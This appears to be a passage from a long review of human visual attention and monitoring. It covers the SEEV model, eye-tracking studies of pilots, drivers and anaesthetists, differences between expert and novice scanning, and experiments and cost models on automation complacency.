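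The same experiment tested what "expectancy" should refer to. On Senders's panels, the fastest pointers also crossed their limits most often, so nobody could tell whether his participants had adapted to pointer speed or to limit crossings. Byrne and Kirlik varied the correlation between the two, setting it at about 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25 for three groups. In the 0.25 group, pointer speed (bandwidth) had a small influence on dwell time early on and no detectable influence by the end of nearly three hours of watching. Five people are too few to show that the influence had vanished. Still, movement that attracts a beginner's eyes may lose much of its effect once people learn that it predicts little, and an analyst would do better to score expectancy by the rate of events that matter than by pointer speed.

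### Setting the numbers

An analyst lists the areas of interest and the operator's tasks, then scores each area on each term. Gore and colleagues wrote explicit rules for MIDAS, NASA's software for simulating human operators.

| Term | How the analyst scores it in MIDAS |
|---|---|
| Salience | 1 for a change with no increase in brightness, 2 for one with an increase, 3 if the position changes too, 4 for repeated flashing |
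| Effort | Angle from the current point of gaze, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy | None, low, moderate or high, converted to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 |
| Value | Importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up over all the tasks |

Salience in this scheme is a property of events, so a navigation display is salient only while an alert is flashing on it. Effort changes with every eye movement. A panel scores 0.67 when it is 60 degrees from the pilot's gaze and 0.11 when it is 10 degrees away. For expectancy, Gore and colleagues contrast an attitude indicator in turbulence, which changes constantly, with an altimeter in a controlled descent. The altimeter's reading falls at a steady rate, so they give it a bandwidth of zero, which is reasonable only as long as the descent really is under control.

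Goals enter the model through value. In one example, a pilot must avoid collisions, with an importance of 0.8, and hold speed and heading, with an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The left window has a value of 0.34, and the primary flight display and navigation display have values of 0.08 each. If the two tasks swap importance, the front window falls to 0.20 and each of the two displays rises to 0.32. The pilot should now look mostly inside the cockpit, although nothing in view has changed.

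Many studies use ranks instead. Wickens's group arranged areas and tasks in a grid, ranked the cells by priority, and gave them the lowest whole numbers that preserved the order. In aviation, the order of tasks comes from the traditional rule to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. Priorities are harder to fix in advance when the work is open-ended. *Calm Agent* (2026), which discusses interfaces for AI agents running in the background in terms of SEEV, points out that the relevant information depends on the goal the user has delegated and can change during the task.

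### A worked case

Suppose an operator has to watch three displays, one each for the flight path, the automation mode and the engines. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the calculation multiplies expectancy by value.

| Display | Expectancy | Value | Product | Share of looks | Share if the operator expects half as many mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path | 3 | 3 | 9 | 64% | 72% |
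| Mode | 1 | 3 | 3 | 21% | 12% |
| Engines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14% | 16% |

The mode display matters as much as the flight path, but the operator looks at it only a third as often because it changes less often. If the operator comes to expect mode changes half as often, the display's product falls from 3 to 1.5 and the total from 14 to 12.5, so its share of looks drops to 12 percent. This cuts its share by almost half, although a mode change would be just as important as before.

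With addition, the same scores give the mode display 31 percent at first and 28 percent after the change. The two formulas could therefore lead an analyst to opposite conclusions about whether operators will neglect a rare but important message. Byrne and Kirlik's result favours addition, but every gauge in their experiment produced some alarms in every session, so they did not test a display on which nothing happens for hours.

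### Tests with pilots and drivers

Wickens and his colleagues first tested the model in experiments with trained pilots between 2001 and 2003. They used only expectancy and value because they assumed that salience and effort would have little influence on experts. In Byrne and Kirlik's account, two of the experiments compared ordinary flight under air traffic control with "free flight", in which pilots take more responsibility for avoiding other aircraft. The model explained about 80 percent of the variance in scanning, where 100 percent would mean a perfect linear relationship between predicted and observed dwell times. It explained about 95 percent in an experiment that varied the amount of traffic and in another that added radio communications.

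*Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, describes 12 instrument-rated pilots in a realistic simulator. They received information about traffic and flight parameters by voice, on a display, or both, while looking out for other aircraft. An expected value model accounted for 94 percent of the variance in their scanning and 90 percent in a second experiment. The researchers had derived the model from an earlier experiment, which makes the result more convincing than an equally close fit to data used to develop it.

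Horrey, Wickens and Consalus (2006) tested SEEV in a driving simulator, where people drove while using an in-vehicle display placed near the line of sight or lower down. The model explained more than 90 percent of the variance. But Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues point out in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections* that the model distinguished only two areas of interest, the display and the entire outside world.

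Cassavaugh and colleagues asked whether SEEV could also predict which things in the outside world drivers look at. Eight experienced drivers drove about 18 kilometres of simulated road with seven intersections. A simple model with three areas predicted that they would spend 82 percent of the time looking ahead, 6 percent on the dashboard and 12 percent elsewhere. It explained 75 percent of the variance. The researchers then treated each vehicle, traffic light and sign near an intersection as its own area of interest and made separate predictions for each three-second period. The average variance explained dropped to 3.4 percent. Random parameters explained 6.2 percent, which was not meaningfully different.

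The detailed model had several limitations. Its scores came from another group of people, who rated still pictures of the vehicles and signs. An ambulance therefore had the same priority whether it was approaching the driver's path or moving away. None of the events was dangerous, and a driver needed only a short glance to see that a turning car posed no threat. Cassavaugh and colleagues suggest that future models should score position, speed and heading. These limitations are good reasons not to treat the result as a refutation of SEEV, but they also show how much a prediction depends on choosing the right scores beforehand.

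### Why a high correlation can mislead

With few areas of interest, a model can fit very well without predicting the shares accurately. In the worked case, the model predicts shares of 64, 21 and 14 percent for the three displays. If the observed shares were 90, 6 and 4 percent, the correlation between prediction and observation would still be 0.99, even though the operator would be looking at the mode display less than a third as often as predicted.

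Ranks contribute to the problem because they show that the flight path changes more often than the mode display, but not whether it changes twice or twenty times as often. Raising the flight path's expectancy from 3 to 5 would keep the same order but increase its predicted share from 64 to 75 percent. The correlation with the observed looks might hardly change. So a designer can use a study that reports only a correlation to predict which displays will get more attention, but the study is weak evidence about how much each will get.

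Horrey and colleagues partly answered the criticism that almost any numbers would fit. When they scrambled the parameters of their driving model, the fit became much worse, so their choice of numbers had captured something real about the task. Cassavaugh and colleagues also scrambled the parameters of their intersection model, but that model had not fit well to begin with.

In *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019) make the broader complaint that results from SEEV and its descendants have varied greatly with the factors and calculations researchers chose. They propose a rival model in which every term comes from a rating of how important each source is. Its predictions agreed well with behaviour in a five-minute test with 14 students watching four simulated subway fans. But someone still has to supply the importance ratings,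 and the researchers gave them to the participants in this test. The model also has no term for how often a source changes, which mattered little here because all four fans changed speed every second.

### Model fit and situation awareness

If the EV model describes good scanning, people whose eyes follow it closely should know more about what is going on. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* with 31 senior and 30 junior anaesthetists at a German university hospital. The doctors wore eye trackers while they put a simulated patient under general anaesthesia. The researchers divided the procedure into five phases and the scene into four groups of areas: the patient, the monitoring equipment, the documents, and the drugs and other equipment. Three experts set the model's parameters. Across the 20 combinations of phase and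 group, predicted and observed dwell time correlated at 0.78, so the model explained about 61 percent of the variance. That is well below the best results with pilots, but this test had more areas and changing tasks. Senior doctors fitted the model no better than junior ones.

Several things happened in the last phase, while the doctor was inserting a breathing tube. For example, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and one of the operating lights went off. Afterwards the doctors answered questions about their situation awareness, which researchers commonly divide into noticing what is there, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next.

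Doctors who fitted the model more closely noticed slightly more. Fit over the whole procedure correlated at 0.29 with how much they noticed overall, and fit during the last phase correlated at 0.26 with how many clinical facts they got right. Only these two of the six such correlations were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for running six tests. An expert who judged all the doctors' answers rated 16 of them as having good overall awareness of the patient, but those 16 fitted the model no better than the other 45.

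Grundgeiger and colleagues conclude that SEEV can measure noticing, though not understanding. Even the claim about noticing seems too strong. The share of time spent looking at the monitoring equipment predicted correct clinical answers as well as the model did, with a correlation of 0.26. During the last phase, the doctors spent more than 90 percent of their time looking at the patient and less than 1 percent looking at the monitoring equipment. Every doctor's scanning fit the model well, between 0.80 and 0.89, yet only 13 of the 61 noticed the fall in heart rate. Because the fits were so similar, the study had little chance of finding a strong relationship. The doctors could also have heard some of the changes, and SEEV covers only vision. Still, the study shows that a person's scanning can closely match the model's average shares while almost entirely omitting the one source with new information.

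### Simulating an operator in a closed loop

The formula gives average shares of attention over several minutes, but analysts can also run it step by step. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes a simulation that recalculates the attractiveness of every area about three times a second. A weighted random draw then determines whether the simulated eye moves or stays put. This resembles Senders's random model, except that the weights include effort, salience and value, and change as the eye moves. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) reports that such a model predicted performance well in both single-task and multitask monitoring experiments.

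MIDAS also simulates the aircraft and its surroundings. Earlier versions moved the eye according to a table of probabilities from an experienced pilot. During landing, for example, the captain looked through the left front window 90 percent of the time. Such a table can reproduce a known scan but cannot predict how people will look at a new display. With SEEV, the program calculates each look from the current state of the simulated world. What the virtual pilot looks at, and for how long, determines what it detects. Detection triggers actions, the actions change the state of the aircraft, and the new state affects the next look, forming a closed loop. An alert can override the other terms until the eye reaches it, because MIDAS puts no upper limit on salience. Gore and colleagues relied on earlier studies for validation and did not compare the new simulation with human scanning.

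A simulation produces a time for every look, but those times come from the lottery, and the studies of pilots and anaesthetists tested only average shares. Byrne and Kirlik say that SEEV is not a process model, which would reproduce how attention unfolds over time. They defend it as a statement of what any process model has to produce: looks that follow the importance and rate of change of the information.

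The lottery's main weakness is that it makes long lapses extremely rare. If each look lasts 0.4 seconds, a mode display that gets 12 percent of looks has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of going unchecked for 24 seconds. Real operators neglect instruments for that long when another task absorbs them. An analyst can allow for this by lowering a display's value during the other task, but must know when the operator will be busy with it. Wickens and his colleagues have addressed two parts of the problem, with a model of how people switch between tasks and an extension of SEEV for unexpected events, called N-SEEV. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested N-SEEV against pilots' failures to notice such events.

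### Choosing between tasks

The task-switching model, Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM), applies SEEV's idea of attractiveness to whole tasks. It simulates an operator who is too busy to do two things at once. At each step, the operator either continues the current task or switches to another, depending on how difficult, interesting, important and salient the tasks are.

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria based the model on 31 earlier experiments. People preferred to stay with what they were doing about 60 percent of the time. When they had a choice of tasks, they took the easier one 63 percent of the time. The preference for staying cannot explain long lapses by itself. If each step in the model lasts 0.7 seconds, as the researchers suggest, people with a 60 percent chance of staying would switch tasks after less than two seconds on average. Something about the task must hold people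 much more strongly than this preference does.

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues report an experiment with more than 50 students. Participants guided a simulated robotic arm while also managing a spacecraft's air supply. A decision aid helped them diagnose faults in the air system until it disappeared without warning on the last trial. Participants whose robotic arm was on autopilot then spent 83 percent of their time on the air system while dealing with the fault, up from 73 percent on the trial before. A model using interest, salience and difficulty explained 96 percent of the variance across eight conditions.

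That figure overstates how well STOM predicts behaviour. The original model assumed that difficulty puts people off a task. In this experiment people spent longer on the harder task, so the researchers reversed the sign for difficulty after seeing the data. They also left out priority because it had little effect. The instructions made both tasks equally important, so the study could hardly have shown an effect of priority. But an earlier four-task experiment by Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg had also found that priority had little influence on which task people chose.

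These results raise a problem for SEEV because analysts often base its value scores on official priorities, so the scores show where operators should look. Under overload, operators may be guided more by whichever task is hard or interesting. Wickens and his co-authors cite an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after the pilots became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. Any standard ranking would have put altitude first. To predict where the pilots looked, an analyst would have had to score the landing gear by how strongly it held their attention at that moment.

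## How knowledge and expertise direct the scan

To apply SEEV, an analyst must decide how much each source of information matters at each moment. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that pilots judge this from their understanding of the flight, and that this understanding influences their monitoring more than anything else. They think the model's other three terms have less influence in a modern airliner, because the instruments that change fastest are mostly straight in front of the pilot, so high expectancy and low effort coincide, and few displays stand out except during an alert.

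### From a question to a look

A pilot combines a mental model of the aircraft with current readings and past experience to form what Mumaw and colleagues call a situation model, an understanding of what the aircraft is doing now and will probably do next. The pilot knows from the mental model that an aircraft needs more thrust to hold its speed in a climb, and so has a reason to check thrust and airspeed as well as altitude when climbing.

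*A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2020) describes monitoring as a cycle that begins with a question. The pilot notices a gap in the situation model, perhaps because a reading is out of date or a controller has changed the route. The pilot then asks a question, such as whether the aircraft will be low enough at the next waypoint. Next, the pilot works out which display could provide the answer and what it should show if all is well.

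The pilot then looks and compares the reading with the expected value. A small mismatch may be normal fluctuation. A mismatch that is large or keeps growing requires the pilot to correct the flight path or revise the situation model, for instance by realising that the autothrottle is no longer controlling the speed. Any correction creates a new expectation, and checking it starts the next cycle. Alerts and other things the pilot notices without looking for them can also start a cycle.

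Some errors are visible only to a person who expects a particular value. Pilots set the altimeter to the local air pressure, and entering 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22 makes it read 1,000 feet too high. The display looks normal, but a pilot who has followed the weather at the destination and expects a pressure of about 29.2 can catch the mistake.

Knowing which questions to ask helps only if the pilot asks them, so Mumaw and colleagues add task management, in which the pilot keeps deciding whether the current task is finished and which one comes next. The crew that crashed in the Everglades surely knew that altitude mattered, but they were preoccupied with the landing gear and didn't return to checking it.

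This account is based on a literature review and on interviews with pilots, including ten highly experienced airline pilots who explained how they would monitor difficult situations. Interviews can reveal why a pilot looked at something, which an eye tracker cannot record, but people may describe a tidier process than the one they follow. The account also does not predict dwell times, so it is harder to disprove than SEEV. Mumaw and Billman suggest more direct tests in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, such as asking pilots to call out any reading that differs from what they expect.

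### A descent that starts late

Mumaw and colleagues apply the cycle to an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet towards San Francisco. The flight management system, the computer that stores the route, has planned a descent that crosses a waypoint called LOZIT at or below 16,000 feet. The autopilot will fly the descent without further help, but the crew know from experience that the next part of the route is steep, so they want to cross LOZIT well below the limit. They watch the wind and listen to the radio for signs that other traffic might delay them.

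A controller then tells the crew to stay at 31,000 feet past the planned start of the descent. To work out how long they can wait, they can use the common allowance of three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent. Losing 15,000 feet takes 45 miles, so they can treat the point 45 miles before LOZIT as a decision gate and watch their distance from it on the navigation display. A tailwind would carry them further during the descent, so they would have to move the gate farther from LOZIT. They slow down if they can, and plan what to tell the controller if they reach the gate without permission to descend.

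The crew receive the permission before the gate. The aircraft is now above its planned path, so they extend the speed brakes and fly faster to descend more steeply. They expect the mode annunciation to read "VNAV SPD", which means the autopilot is descending at a set speed while off the planned path. The displayed height above the path should decrease quickly, and the annunciation should change to "VNAV PTH" as the aircraft rejoins the path.

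The three-to-one rule also gives altitudes to check along the way. The aircraft should be no higher than 26,000 feet at 30 miles from LOZIT and 21,000 feet at 15 miles. An aircraft at 28,000 feet with 30 miles to go is therefore 2,000 feet too high, even though the altitude reading looks unremarkable by itself.

An analyst who gave the mode annunciation one expectancy score for the whole descent would score it low, because the text seldom changes. But the crew have reason to look at it at two particular moments. SEEV could reproduce those looks only if someone updated its scores during the flight, and that person would need much of the crew's knowledge.

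### The limits of a fixed scan

Most pilots first learn to scan six basic instruments in a small aircraft. They usually learn to return to the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose and wings are level, after checking each of the others. This simple method helps a beginner cover all six. An airliner has many more displays, and Mumaw and colleagues had yet to meet a pilot who had learned a best way to monitor all of them.

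Skilled pilots scan even the basic instruments in different patterns. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Haslbeck and Zhang in which 48 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Nearly 60 percent kept returning to the attitude indicator, while about 30 percent used a more circular or triangular pattern. Among the Airbus A320 pilots, those with the triangular pattern stayed closer to the runway's centreline. A crosswind may have favoured them, because they looked at the heading more often.

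The best instrument to watch also depends on the task. In another study in the same review, 20 pilots flew an approach by hand, and the four who flew best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator. In a third study, 10 pilots flew an approach on autopilot that they should have abandoned. The five who continued had looked more at the attitude indicator and less at the navigation display than the others. These groups are very small, but the results give little support to using one scan pattern for every situation.

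### How experts and novices differ

Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer (1997), in *Visual scanning and pilot expertise*, recorded the eye movements of 12 novice and 12 expert pilots in a simulator. The flight had seven segments with different combinations of heading, altitude and airspeed changes. The experts controlled altitude and speed better, though not heading. They looked at most instruments more often and for less time per visit, and adapted their scan more readily when the task changed. They also understood better how one flight variable affects another. For example, they monitored airspeed as well when changing altitude.

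Later studies that compared pilots with people who had never flown also found that the pilots took shorter, more frequent looks. Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2021), in *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise*, had 16 airline pilots and 16 novices from an aerospace engineering school land a simulated airliner by hand. The pilots averaged about 4,300 flight hours. Their looks lasted 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 for the novices, and the pilots made 188 looks per landing, compared with 138. On some landings, participants also had to read out the distance to the runway at regular intervals. When the readouts were most frequent, the pilots' speed error was 2.9 knots and the novices' was 8.1.

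In *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (2018), Brams, Hooge and colleagues showed half-minute clips of an instrument panel to 24 airline pilots and 26 non-pilots, who had to click on any instrument that froze. The pilots got 64 percent of the clips right and the non-pilots 48 percent. The pilots again took shorter looks (0.51 seconds, against 0.68 for the non-pilots) and looked out of the window, which was irrelevant to the task, about a quarter as often.

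After an instrument froze, the pilots first looked at it within 2.7 seconds on average, but took 9.4 seconds to click on it. A frozen instrument looks normal at a glance. To detect the fault, a person has to know that the reading should have changed, which probably explains part of the delay.

Glance length may be a much weaker sign of expertise among people who can already fly. Vantrepotte, Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Pilot Expertise on Visual Scanning and Precision of Flight Maneuvers*, analysed 33 French Air Force pilots. The novices averaged 10 hours on the aircraft type, the cadets 45 and the instructors 521. The groups did not differ significantly in the length of their fixations or the number per minute. Mumaw and colleagues checked six studies that other researchers had cited as evidence that experts take shorter looks. In four, the novices were still working on a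 first licence or beginning instrument training. US airlines hire pilots with at least 1,500 hours, who may have little left to gain in how fast they read their instruments.

The French pilots did differ in what they looked at. During descents, the instructors spent 22 percent of their time on the pitch indicator, which shows the angle of the nose, compared with 15 percent for cadets and 9 percent for novices. A change in pitch soon affects altitude and speed, so the pitch indicator gives early warning of changes in both. The instructors may have been using pitch to predict altitude and speed, although the researchers did not ask them.

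### Do expert scans cause better monitoring?

Some of the benefit must come from the scan, because a pilot cannot read an instrument without looking at it. But copying the visible features of an expert's scan may not be enough. Brams and colleagues also compared their eight best pilots with their eight worst. Both groups' looks lasted about equally long, but the best pilots looked at each area less often, an average of 68 times compared with 85. They also made fewer jumps between opposite sides of the panel. Pilots as a whole had looked more often than non-pilots, so if frequent looks made them better, the best pilots should have looked most often.

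Experiments that change people's scans provide stronger evidence. Bellenkes (1999), in *The Use of Expert Pilot Performance Models to Facilitate Cockpit Visual Scan Training*, tested whether people could learn from models of expert performance. Mumaw and colleagues report that cues showing participants where an expert would look did not improve their control of the aircraft, and that participants abandoned the scan once the cues stopped. In a later experiment, people with no flying experience who were taught how the controls affect the aircraft did much better than the more experienced pilots in two earlier experiments, though other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

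Copying a scan has worked elsewhere. Lounis and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices looked for potential collisions on a radar screen. Those who saw experts' eye movements drawn over the screen improved more than those who received only instructions. An expert's gaze can show which aircraft to compare, which is most of what a novice needs to know for that task. A student pilot who is cued to look at the airspeed, however, still needs to know what the airspeed should be.

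Expert scans therefore seem to help mainly when the person using them also knows how to interpret each reading. Even qualified pilots can lack that knowledge. In a Boeing 747-400 simulator, nine pilots looked at a mode that would prevent their planned descent and left it unchanged.

### When experience narrows what people check

Experts save time by ignoring what they consider irrelevant. This helped the pilots who ignored the window in Brams and colleagues' test, because the experimenters had put all the faults on the instrument panel. Ignoring information can also be harmless in a more realistic setting. Mumaw and colleagues cite a study of 12 airline crews in which some pilots left an instrument unchecked for more than 30 seconds during an approach, with no overall effect on performance.

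The danger is greater when the pilot's idea of what matters is wrong. The radio signal that guides aircraft down the glide path is very reliable, so pilots don't expect it to fail. But an aircraft parked in front of the transmitter can distort the signal so that it guides a landing aircraft down too steeply. The glide-path display looks the same either way, so the evidence is in other readings, such as a descent faster than the usual 800 to 1,000 feet a minute. An experienced pilot can more easily recognise that rate as abnormal, but may also see less reason to check it. Long experience of reliable automation can also lead people to check less.

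A reading can also match an expectation for the wrong reason. On flight 1951, a quick check of the thrust levers would at first have reassured the crew, because the faulty altimeter had produced the idle thrust they expected.

Vantrepotte and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Haslbeck and others in which less experienced pilots checked their instruments more systematically than experts did. They take this to mean that expertise refines attention. It could also mean that experts give up some protection against surprises, because a systematic check, though slower, can find a problem nobody thought to look for.

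### Two pilots, one pattern

An airliner has a second pilot partly to catch what the first misses. One pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four realistic flight segments, swapping roles, with and without the autopilot. The analysis covered 375 shorter manoeuvring segments before the aircraft lined up with the runway.

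| Average dwell time (seconds) | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot on attitude indicator | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot on attitude indicator | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot on navigation indicator | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot on navigation indicator | 36.4 | 50.5 |

When the autopilot was on, the crew's combined time looking at the attitude indicator fell by about two thirds. The flying pilot had less reason to look at it, no longer having to hold the aircraft's attitude by hand, but the monitoring pilot also looked at it less and turned more to navigation. The two pilots had divided the work to some extent with the autopilot off, but their looking times became almost equal once it was on.

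Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may explain some accidents that investigators blamed on "inadequate" monitoring. If both pilots neglect the same instrument, the second pilot adds little protection. The totals alone do not establish how often this happens, because two pilots who spend equal time on an instrument could be looking at it in turn, which would cover it well.

There is some evidence that the monitoring pilot's choices matter. Mumaw and colleagues review a study in which 12 crews unexpectedly had to abandon a landing. The monitoring pilots in the six crews that handled it best spent 19 percent of their time looking at airspeed, compared with less than 12 percent for those in the other crews.

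Two pilots with similar training and the same picture of the flight look in the same places, as would be expected if understanding directs the eyes. Giving them different questions to answer can separate their scans. In a sample briefing from *Monitoring for Flight Path Management* (Feary, Mumaw and Billman, 2020), the flying pilot asks the other to watch the height above the planned path and to speak up if "VNAV PTH" has not returned by 15 nautical miles before the waypoint. The monitoring pilot then has a specific reason to check a line of text that would otherwise be easy to ignore.

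## How reliable automation draws monitoring away

Checking a machine that works well rarely reveals anything new, as with the dead dial in Senders's laboratory, and the person supervising it usually has other work to do. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. A reliable system warrants fewer checks than an unreliable one, so researchers have long disagreed about whether people who miss its failures were checking too little.

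### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked at a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to step in when the routine failed.

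*Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), a replication, describes the third task. Four engine gauges drift into abnormal values 16 times every ten minutes. Normally the automation resets the gauge. When it doesn't, the participant has ten seconds to notice and correct the fault by hand. If the participant doesn't, the gauge resets and the computer records a miss without telling the participant. At high reliability (87.5 percent) the automation corrects 14 of the 16 malfunctions and leaves two for the participant. At low reliability (56.25 percent) it leaves seven.

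In the 1993 experiment, the automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer automation failures than those with variable reliability. Participants with constantly low reliability did not do significantly better than those with constantly high reliability, although they had many more failures to find.

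Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the gauges with no other task. Those participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and automation alone did not make people miss them. People missed failures when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management.

### Competition from manual tasks

That contrast is central to how Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They treat it as a matter of how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people favour the manual tasks, which will not get done otherwise. They find complacency in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They also argue that complacency overlaps with automation bias, and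 that attention plays a central part in both. People show automation bias when they act on a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

In SEEV terms, the manual tasks often have higher value than the automated one, and they have higher expectancy because a hand-flown target moves all the time. Effort seems to matter less. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe two unsuccessful attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where looking at it takes almost no effort. They also cite an experiment in which people caught more failures as the automation became less reliable, but even at low reliability they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

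Merritt and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey accept that favouring the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. If so, some participants in these experiments may have missed failures even though they divided their attention sensibly.

### How often should a supervisor look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had raised this objection in 2000. Even an operator who times every look as well as possible will miss some failures, because they must sometimes look elsewhere. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki were also worried about blame, and Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in accident investigations, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the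 fault of poor systems design".

A simple model shows what such a standard looks like. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each look costs c, because it takes time from other work. Failures arrive at random at rate f, and an unnoticed failure costs L per minute until the next look reveals it. A supervisor who looks every τ minutes pays c/τ per minute for looking. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts τ/2 minutes before the supervisor finds it, and late discovery costs fLτ/2 per minute. The total is

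c/τ + fLτ/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, at

τ = √(2c/(fL)).

The table takes c = 1 and L = 50.

| Average time between failures | Best interval between looks | Average delay in noticing a failure | Failures noticed within 5 minutes | Total cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 100% | 1.00 |
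| 1,000 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 79% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% | 0.10 |

All three supervisors follow the best possible policy, but an experimenter who gave them five minutes to notice each failure would score the first as perfect and the third as missing three failures out of four. This illustrates Moray and Inagaki's objection that we should expect a low detection rate from a sensible person supervising a very reliable machine.

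In the model, when failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes only ten times longer, such as 20 minutes instead of 2. A supervisor who mistakenly cut back in proportion, to one look every 200 minutes, would raise the total to about five times its minimum. Looking every 40 minutes instead of every 20 adds only 25 percent to the total, so a supervisor could look half as often as is optimal for a long time without seeing any reason to change.

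### What the eye movements showed

Parasuraman and colleagues watched their participants' eyes only informally, on video, and saw no systematic difference in scanning between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker that took 30 measurements a second. They assigned 24 people to four groups of six. The automation's reliability stayed high for one group, stayed low for another, and alternated for the other two, starting high in one and low in the other.

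The constant-high group again detected the fewest failures, and it went significantly longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. Across the whole experiment, longer gaps correlated with lower detection (r = −0.57), so part of the explanation is that people were not looking when the failures happened.

A low failure rate could not by itself explain the poor detection. In blocks when the alternating groups also had highly reliable automation, with only two failures per block, they still caught more than the constant-high group did. This is weaker evidence against the rational account than it seems, because the alternating groups had good reason to keep checking. They had recently seen many failures, and nobody told them that reliability had changed. Over two hours they met 54 failures, compared with 24 for the constant-high group.

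The constant-low group is a better test because its members met 84 failures, the most of any group. On the rational account, they should have looked often and detected failures well. In 1993 people in this condition did badly, which suggests that constant reliability made them complacent regardless of the failure rate. This result is the hardest to reconcile with sensible checking, but Bagheri and Jamieson could not reproduce it. In their replication, the constant-low group did about as well as the alternating groups and looked about as often. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some undocumented detail of procedure differed between the experiments.

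Bagheri and Jamieson also argued against complacency from how the gaps between looks changed over time. If long exposure to reliable automation makes people complacent, the gaps should keep growing, but in the constant-high group they grew for the first three ten-minute blocks and then shrank towards those of the other groups. This evidence is weaker than they make it sound, because the change over time did not differ significantly between groups. The gaps also began to shrink at the start of the second session, just after participants had first rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own monitoring, and those questions may have reminded them to check.

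None of this establishes how often the participants should have looked. Bagheri and Jamieson addressed that question in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the three tasks, and the best strategy under it was the same however reliable the automation was.

That seems to contradict the square-root formula, but the ten-second limit makes a large difference. A failure that disappears after ten seconds does not go on accumulating cost until someone finds it. The participant either catches it or misses it. Looking more often than every ten seconds gains nothing, and looking every τ seconds, when τ is longer than ten, catches a share 10/τ of the failures. If a look costs c and a miss costs M, with f now counted per second, the cost per second is

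c/τ + fM(1 − 10/τ) = fM + (c − 10fM)/τ.

When 10fM is greater than c, this is lowest at τ = 10. When 10fM is smaller than c, the best policy is never to look. Looking every ten seconds is therefore best at high reliability if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a look, and at low reliability if it is more than about nine times as bad. Above the higher threshold, people in both groups should look every ten seconds, even though the low-reliability group has three and a half times as many failures to find. This calculation is simpler than Bagheri and Jamieson's, but it shows how the best time between looks can be the same at different levels of reliability.

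By Bagheri and Jamieson's own model, the constant-high group monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as evidence against complacency. But if these participants looked less often than the others when the best rate was the same for everyone, they probably did under-check, at least early on, which is what Moray and Inagaki asked researchers to show. The improvement then suggests only that people can correct the error. How large the error was depends on the penalties in the model, which the researchers had to choose.

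Other eye-tracking work is consistent with some under-checking but doesn't compare how often people check with how often they should. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which operators who missed automation failures had looked at the automated process less than operators who caught them. But the operators who looked less could still have been looking as often as they should.

### Task load, priority and trust

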